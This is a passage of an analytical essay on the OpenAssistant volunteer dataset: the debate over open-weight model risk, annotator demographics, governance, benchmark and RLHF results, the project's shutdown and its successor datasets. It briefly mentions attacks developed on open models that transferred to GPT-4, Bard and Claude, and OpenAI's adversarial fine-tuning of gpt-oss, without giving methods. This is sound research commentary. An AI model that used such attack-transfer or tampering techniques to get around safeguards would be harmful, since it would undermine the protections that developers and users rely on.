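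They also argued that the lessons of open-source software don't transfer well to AI. Publishing code usually helps defenders more than attackers, but flaws in large models take longer to study and are harder to fix. This is the best reply to LAION's claim that openness makes AI safer, since finding a flaw is only useful if someone can fix it.

Research on open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones. Seger and colleagues cite, as a danger of open release, a study in which researchers used open models to develop attacks that also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the same study among the safety research that open models make possible. Both descriptions are accurate, since the study showed the companies a weakness they might otherwise have missed and also made it public.

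Seger and colleagues wrote that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI, and they were not arguing for withdrawing OpenAssistant. Their concern was models "likely to be developed in the near future" that might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. For those models, they recommended a thorough risk assessment, including what others could modify the model to do, and alternatives to open-sourcing, such as staged release or controlled access for researchers.

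### Risk compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues answered that studies of misuse often leave out a comparison. What matters, they argued, is marginal risk, the extra harm a release makes possible beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds little. They proposed six steps for assessing a threat:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
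2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. One was the cybersecurity part of Seger and colleagues' paper, which described the creation of malware in broad terms but did not compare open models with closed ones or with what attackers can find online. The study of biological weapons had a similar gap. The only complete analysis was about AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

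Kapoor and colleagues then applied their approach to two threats, and the results did not always favour openness. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers and defenders had used such tools for years, and ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both detected the same flaw in a sample of code. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual deepfakes. Open image models can run on a phone or laptop, users can adapt them to depict a particular person, and removing models that have already spread is not feasible.

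The authors acknowledge that their approach cannot assess a threat nobody has thought of and does not weigh risks against benefits. Their judgement on vulnerability searches also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance. Several of the 25 authors worked for organizations that publish or host open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

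The remaining disagreement is about who has to prove what. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study does not show that a risk is small. A release cannot be reversed, so somebody has to judge a powerful model's dangers before any evidence of harm exists, rather than publish it and watch for misuse. OpenAssistant was easy to judge because it was weaker than a chatbot anyone could already use for free. Its main addition was that it answered requests that the other chatbot refused, which gives little help to an attacker when the answers are poor.

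### What openness lets people check

The central finding of the survey by Liesenfeld and colleagues was that openness comes in degrees. Many projects that called themselves open shared only the model, while others also described or published the training data. Projects could also inherit legal restrictions from earlier ones. AIhub's *“Open” alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise* (2023) gives the example of Falcon 40B-instruct, whose makers encouraged commercial use although one of its datasets was strictly for research.

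Mark Dingemanse, one of the survey's three authors, criticised companies that cited existential risk as a reason for secrecy. He told AIhub that closedness had let OpenAI hide exploitative labour practices, and that talk of existential risk distracted from current harms like biased output and spam. The second point is weaker, because a model can be biased today and dangerous later. The survey recorded what developers disclosed, not whether their models were safe or whether anyone had examined them.

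Weights alone allow only some kinds of checking. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the training data to trace the source of a bias or find out whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. OpenAssistant's fully open Pythia version provided that data, but most open-weight models do not.

The most serious case involved LAION's own image data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 entries suspected of pointing to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of over five billion image links and captions. Outside organizations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION took the dataset offline and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

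Supporters of openness can say that the Observatory could make this discovery only because LAION had published the links. Outsiders can't search a closed company's training images in the same way, so a lack of scandals there proves little. Critics can say that LAION released the dataset in March 2022 with inadequate filtering, and that anyone could download it and train models on it for more than a year and a half before the discovery. Taking the dataset offline did not delete those copies or retrain those models.

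### Open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models have since become far more capable than OpenAssistant, and the concern has shifted from rude or false answers to organized misuse. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) warned in November that open-source AI was spreading among malicious non-state groups and that policy had not kept pace. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that China has embraced such models, and that researchers think this is narrowing its gap with the United States. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints.

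OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, comes closer than warnings of growing risk to measuring how much open models add to that risk. The company tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. The study was roughly what both camps had asked for, because it allowed for tampering and included a comparison. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the study covered one model at one time.

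Comparisons with closed models become less reassuring as those models improve, because an open model can remain behind the best closed ones and still become able to help with an attack. Seger and colleagues warned in 2023 that some dangerous systems would "sit behind the frontier" and that developers should be careful about releasing those too.

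## How well did OpenAssistant work as an experiment in community-built alignment data?

OpenAssistant achieved its main aim of producing data for other developers to use. It did less well as an exercise in democracy or as a lasting institution. The contributors who answered a survey were mostly young men, volunteers applied rules the organizers wrote, and the project closed less than a year after it began.

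### Who took part

Kilcher and colleagues reported that 89.1% of their annotators identified as male and that the median age was 26. These figures come only from a survey they announced on the project's Discord server. By the first version of the paper, 226 people had answered, including 201 men and 10 women. By the final version, 270 had answered, about 2% of all volunteers.

The true proportions could be different. People who used the website without joining Discord probably never saw the survey, and it was in English, although Spanish was the second most common language in the dataset. The team planned to translate it and to email registered users. The project grew out of the open-source machine-learning community, so the other 98% were unlikely to be evenly balanced, but the survey doesn't show how unbalanced they were.

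A small number of heavy users also supplied a large share of the messages, and the team acknowledged that their values and interests are overrepresented. It suspected that some people had used automated tools to enter text. The data therefore contains fewer points of view than the figure of 13,500 contributors suggests. This matters more for ranking answers than for writing them, because one person can write many good answers, but a few prolific rankers can skew the reward model towards their own taste.

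About 96% of the 270 survey respondents were glad to have contributed and 62% found the tasks enjoyable, though 41% found them repetitive. However, volunteers who had become bored and left were less likely to answer. A more informative result is that 111 respondents had never contributed to a community project before, so OpenAssistant attracted people from outside the usual circle of open-source developers.

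### Who set the rules

The project's guidelines required rankers to penalize replies without adequate warnings, whatever their own beliefs. A volunteer who thought chatbots warn people too much was supposed to mark down the reply they preferred. Ranking was thus closer to applying a set standard than to voting on how an assistant should behave.

There were good reasons to ask volunteers to set their beliefs aside. Consistent ratings make better training data, and if volunteers had ranked by taste, the reward model would have learned the taste of whoever took part. Because the group was so lopsided, the request may also have made the data fairer.

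The team made one attempt to check the result, giving a model trained on the data some of the political questionnaires that the researcher David Rozado had earlier given ChatGPT. It sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one. The model scored as more politically balanced and varied than ChatGPT, though the team called this very preliminary. A balanced score could reflect the rule about presenting two viewpoints, but inconsistent answers would also produce one.

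The slogan of democratization implied more than consistent marking. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (Subramonian, Gautam et al., 2024) examined 506 papers from leading AI venues that used words such as "democracy" and "democratize". Of the 213 about democratization, 59% did not state how it would come about and 75% did not state its purpose. The word mostly meant easier access, and the authors advised researchers to write "access" instead. One person labelled these causes and goals from short excerpts and could have missed explanations elsewhere in a paper, but the authors also read 30 of the papers in full and found no better explanations.

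OpenAssistant's paper does better than most by this standard. It specifies what should be democratized (research on aligning language models), how (through a public dataset) and why (to make research more inclusive), but these are all about access too.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test, based on how much power an organization has handed to a democratic process. It defines such a process as one where participants are in some way equal at an essential stage. Aviv Ovadya had also worked on the four senses of "democratize" that Seger and colleagues set out.

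| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organization decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the organization's decision |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the organization amends or vetoes it by a set procedure |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition is met |
| 5 | Also decides when and how democratic processes are used |

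Ovadya and colleagues did not rate OpenAssistant, but their levels can be applied to it fairly easily. The project was somewhere between level 0 and level 1 in how it set the rules for the assistant. Volunteers could propose changes on GitHub or rate each guideline in a survey, which let them make suggestions but didn't give them an equal vote. They had more power over individual replies, because every ranker's ballot counted the same and a program merged the ballots. But moderators could still delete messages, and the organizers chose which data to train on.

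Meta's Oversight Board, one of the framework's examples, has a similar split. Its rulings on individual posts are binding (level 4), but its opinions on general policy are only advisory (level 1). Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project did nearly the reverse of OpenAssistant. It asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge the principles themselves, but Anthropic's researchers adapted the results, and the company used only one clause in training a model it deployed. Ovadya and colleagues put the project at level 1.

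The framework also covers the quality of the process. OpenAssistant was easy for outsiders to inspect because it published its guidelines, settings and method of merging votes. It was weak on representation, and the ranking task involved no deliberation.

But a small research chatbot probably didn't need to be democratic in this sense. Ovadya and colleagues accept that individuals should ideally make most choices about AI for themselves. They think the case for collective decisions is strongest when a decision has substantial effects on outsiders who can't easily avoid them. Anyone who disliked OpenAssistant's rules could ignore the chatbot, or take the data, filter it differently and train another one. Access was a reasonable goal for a project of this size, and calling it "access" would have been more accurate.

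### What the data did for the models

The volunteers and moderators removed much of the worst material. The team ran Detoxify, an automated toxicity detector, on 74,781 messages in five languages. The 3,422 deleted messages had an average toxicity score of 4.6%, against 1.0% for those that stayed, and the gap was proportionally wider for sexually explicit content (1.39% against 0.18%). The deleted messages still scored low on average, partly because moderators also removed inaccurate or badly written ones, and because deleting a message removed all the replies beneath it. Toxicity scores don't measure accuracy, which the guidelines put first.

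The final paper's own results show less consistent gains over the base models on standard tests than the paper claims. The scores below are averages over seven sets of questions on topics such as reading comprehension, common sense and school science.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B, OpenAssistant data mixed with other datasets | 72.29 | 74.40 | +2.11 |
| Falcon-40B, OpenAssistant data only | 72.29 | 74.04 | +1.75 |
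| Pythia-12B | 60.33 | 60.28 | −0.05 |

Pythia, the fully open model, did not improve, though its drop is too small to matter. The paper has no proper before-and-after comparison for LLaMA, because it compares the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter models with a 65-billion-parameter base model.

The highest Falcon score is partly due to data from outside OpenAssistant. According to the training settings in the appendix, OpenAssistant supplied 29,899 of about 88,400 examples in that mixture, roughly a third. Another 16,963 came from the Vicuna dataset, a set of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The second row is a fairer measure of the volunteers' work, and it shows most of the improvement.

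These tests are also a poor measure of what the volunteers were trying to teach. A base model learns most of its facts and common sense from the text it first trains on, and ten thousand conversations add little. The conversations mainly teach it to behave as an assistant, and it might get much better at that without scoring any higher on these tests. The preference study could have measured this improvement, but its result depended heavily on a few prompts that GPT-3.5 had refused to answer or answered evasively.

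### Why RLHF disappointed

In April 2023 the team expected RLHF to improve its LLaMA models significantly, but the results were mixed. RLHF raised the 30-billion-parameter model's Vicuna Elo rating from 979 to 1068. For this rating, a language model compares chatbots' answers and a formula from chess turns the results into scores. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 89 points means winning about five comparisons in eight. But on HumanEval, which tests whether a model's code works, the share of problems the model solved fell from 20% to 15%.

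Kilcher and colleagues thought the cause might be that the reward model had learned from human replies but had to score machine replies. People make spelling mistakes, forget formatting or give up after one line, and the guidelines told rankers to penalize replies that such errors made hard to read. A chatbot's replies are nearly always tidy, and the bad ones tend to be fluent but false. A reward model that has learned to recognize careless writing will be little help in telling true answers from invented ones when both are fluent.

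This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it. Testing it would require having people rank the model's own answers, training a second reward model on those rankings and comparing the two reward models. RLHF itself may be a simpler explanation for the drop in coding. Ouyang and colleagues had found that it made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tasks, even though OpenAI's labellers had ranked the models' own outputs.

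### What other developers did with the data

The most favourable assessment of the data comes from Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. In *Aligning Open Language Models*, a 2024 lecture at Stanford, he called OpenAssistant probably the first major success of the period after ChatGPT's release. Hugging Face used an OpenAssistant model to launch its chat service, HuggingChat, and AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test for chatbots, took some of its prompts from OpenAssistant's data. Lambert's account is one informed researcher's recollection, not a count of how many projects used the data.

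The best-known reuse was Guanaco, a family of models that Tim Dettmers and colleagues released in 2023 with QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning large models with much less memory. They trained Guanaco on a filtered version of the OpenAssistant data, which Lambert said was still the most popular version a year later. They found that about 9,000 OpenAssistant examples made a better chatbot than a 450,000-example sample of FLAN v2, a collection built mostly from older language tasks, though models trained on FLAN v2 did better on a test of academic knowledge. These results are stronger evidence for the volunteers' work than the OpenAssistant team's own benchmarks, because the QLoRA researchers had no stake in the project and compared several datasets on the same base models.

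The human rankings had less influence than the human replies. At the end of the lecture, Lambert complained that two or three datasets were driving all the research on open alignment. He named Anthropic's preference data, UltraFeedback and Nectar, but not OpenAssistant. OpenAssistant's rankings were still useful for choosing which replies to train on. The team's Falcon mixture, for instance, kept only the two best-ranked replies to a prompt.

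### Why the project stopped

In *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Willison summarized Kilcher's shutdown video of 24 October 2023. According to Willison, Kilcher declared victory because other teams had used the dataset, but also admitted that running the servers and handling moderation had become more work than the team could justify.

Some users were angry at how this happened. In a GitHub post titled *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita accused the leaders of promising a revolution and then falling silent. A contributor replied that there had been an announcement on Discord in September, that funding such a project was hard and expensive, and that everyone involved was basically a volunteer. JuliaBonita objected that very few people who cared about OpenAssistant were on Discord. The complaint about communication seems fair, since the survey had missed most contributors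 for much the same reason.

A reply on behalf of the project explained more plainly that all the founders had jobs, companies or other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers were willing to contribute or take over the management. Thousands of people had been willing to write a prompt or rank a few answers, but hardly anyone could replace the few who kept the system running. The reply invited anyone who wanted to revive OpenAssistant to get in touch.

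The closure also showed how much the project depended on borrowed computers. LAION had aimed for a model that could run on a single high-end consumer graphics card, but one user in the GitHub thread complained that the models needed a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Theirs had 11, which they thought was well above average. Users without a large enough card could use OpenAssistant only while someone else paid for the servers.

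The dataset was much cheaper to keep online. LAION directs visitors to OASST2, the final version, which they can still download from Hugging Face. In a December 2025 entry, the European Open Source AI Index calls the project an early initiative to bolster the open-source community. However, some of the pages that documented the training hardware no longer open, and the index found no packaged release of the model. It counts the paper as only partial documentation because the paper describes the conversations but not the base model. The index does not measure how good a model is, so a favourable entry means that people can inspect OpenAssistant and is not a recommendation to use it.

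### What replaced the volunteers

While volunteers were writing OpenAssistant's answers, other developers had found a faster method. For Alpaca, a Stanford model from March 2023, developers started with 175 tasks and had an OpenAI model write more like them, along with the answers. This produced 52,000 examples with almost no human writers. Lambert said the drawback is that most such data is repetitive, which makes a model worse at handling unfamiliar requests. A model trained on the output of another company's model also picks up that company's decisions about what to refuse, which is awkward for a project that wants independence.

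Other developers collected conversations that people were having anyway. ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's training data, was a browser plug-in that let people share their ChatGPT conversations. Lambert called the resulting datasets legally grey, because their makers released them without the users' consent. WildChat, from the Allen Institute, had clearer terms: people used a chatbot for free and agreed at the start that the institute would collect and publish their conversations. Conversations collected this way contain realistic questions, but a model writes the answers.

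Researchers who still wanted human judgements began to choose their participants more deliberately. The closest successor to OpenAssistant is the Aya dataset (2024). Cohere's research laboratory organized about 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries, who wrote and edited about 204,000 examples in 65 languages. Unlike OpenAssistant, which accepted anyone who volunteered, Aya recruited fluent speakers in order to cover languages that other datasets neglected.

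PRISM, also from 2024, studied disagreement. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies, and linked each person's ratings to a profile of their background and views. The participants included samples that matched the populations of Britain and the United States. Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) was larger, with almost 200,000 comparisons by paid annotators in five countries. Both projects kept the differences between people that OpenAssistant's merged rankings had hidden. But their participants mainly judged what models had written, so neither adds much of the human-written text that Lambert had asked for.

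Payment gave these researchers more control over who took part but made them dependent on a budget. In *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2025), Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the leading AI companies still collected most human feedback and kept it private. They drew on the experience of open-source software and citizen science to look for ways to sustain an open alternative. They mainly proposed that people give feedback to specialized models they use themselves, so that they benefit when the models improve and have a reason to continue. OpenAssistant offered its volunteers leaderboard points and a free chatbot, but the chatbot lasted only as long as its founders had time to run it.
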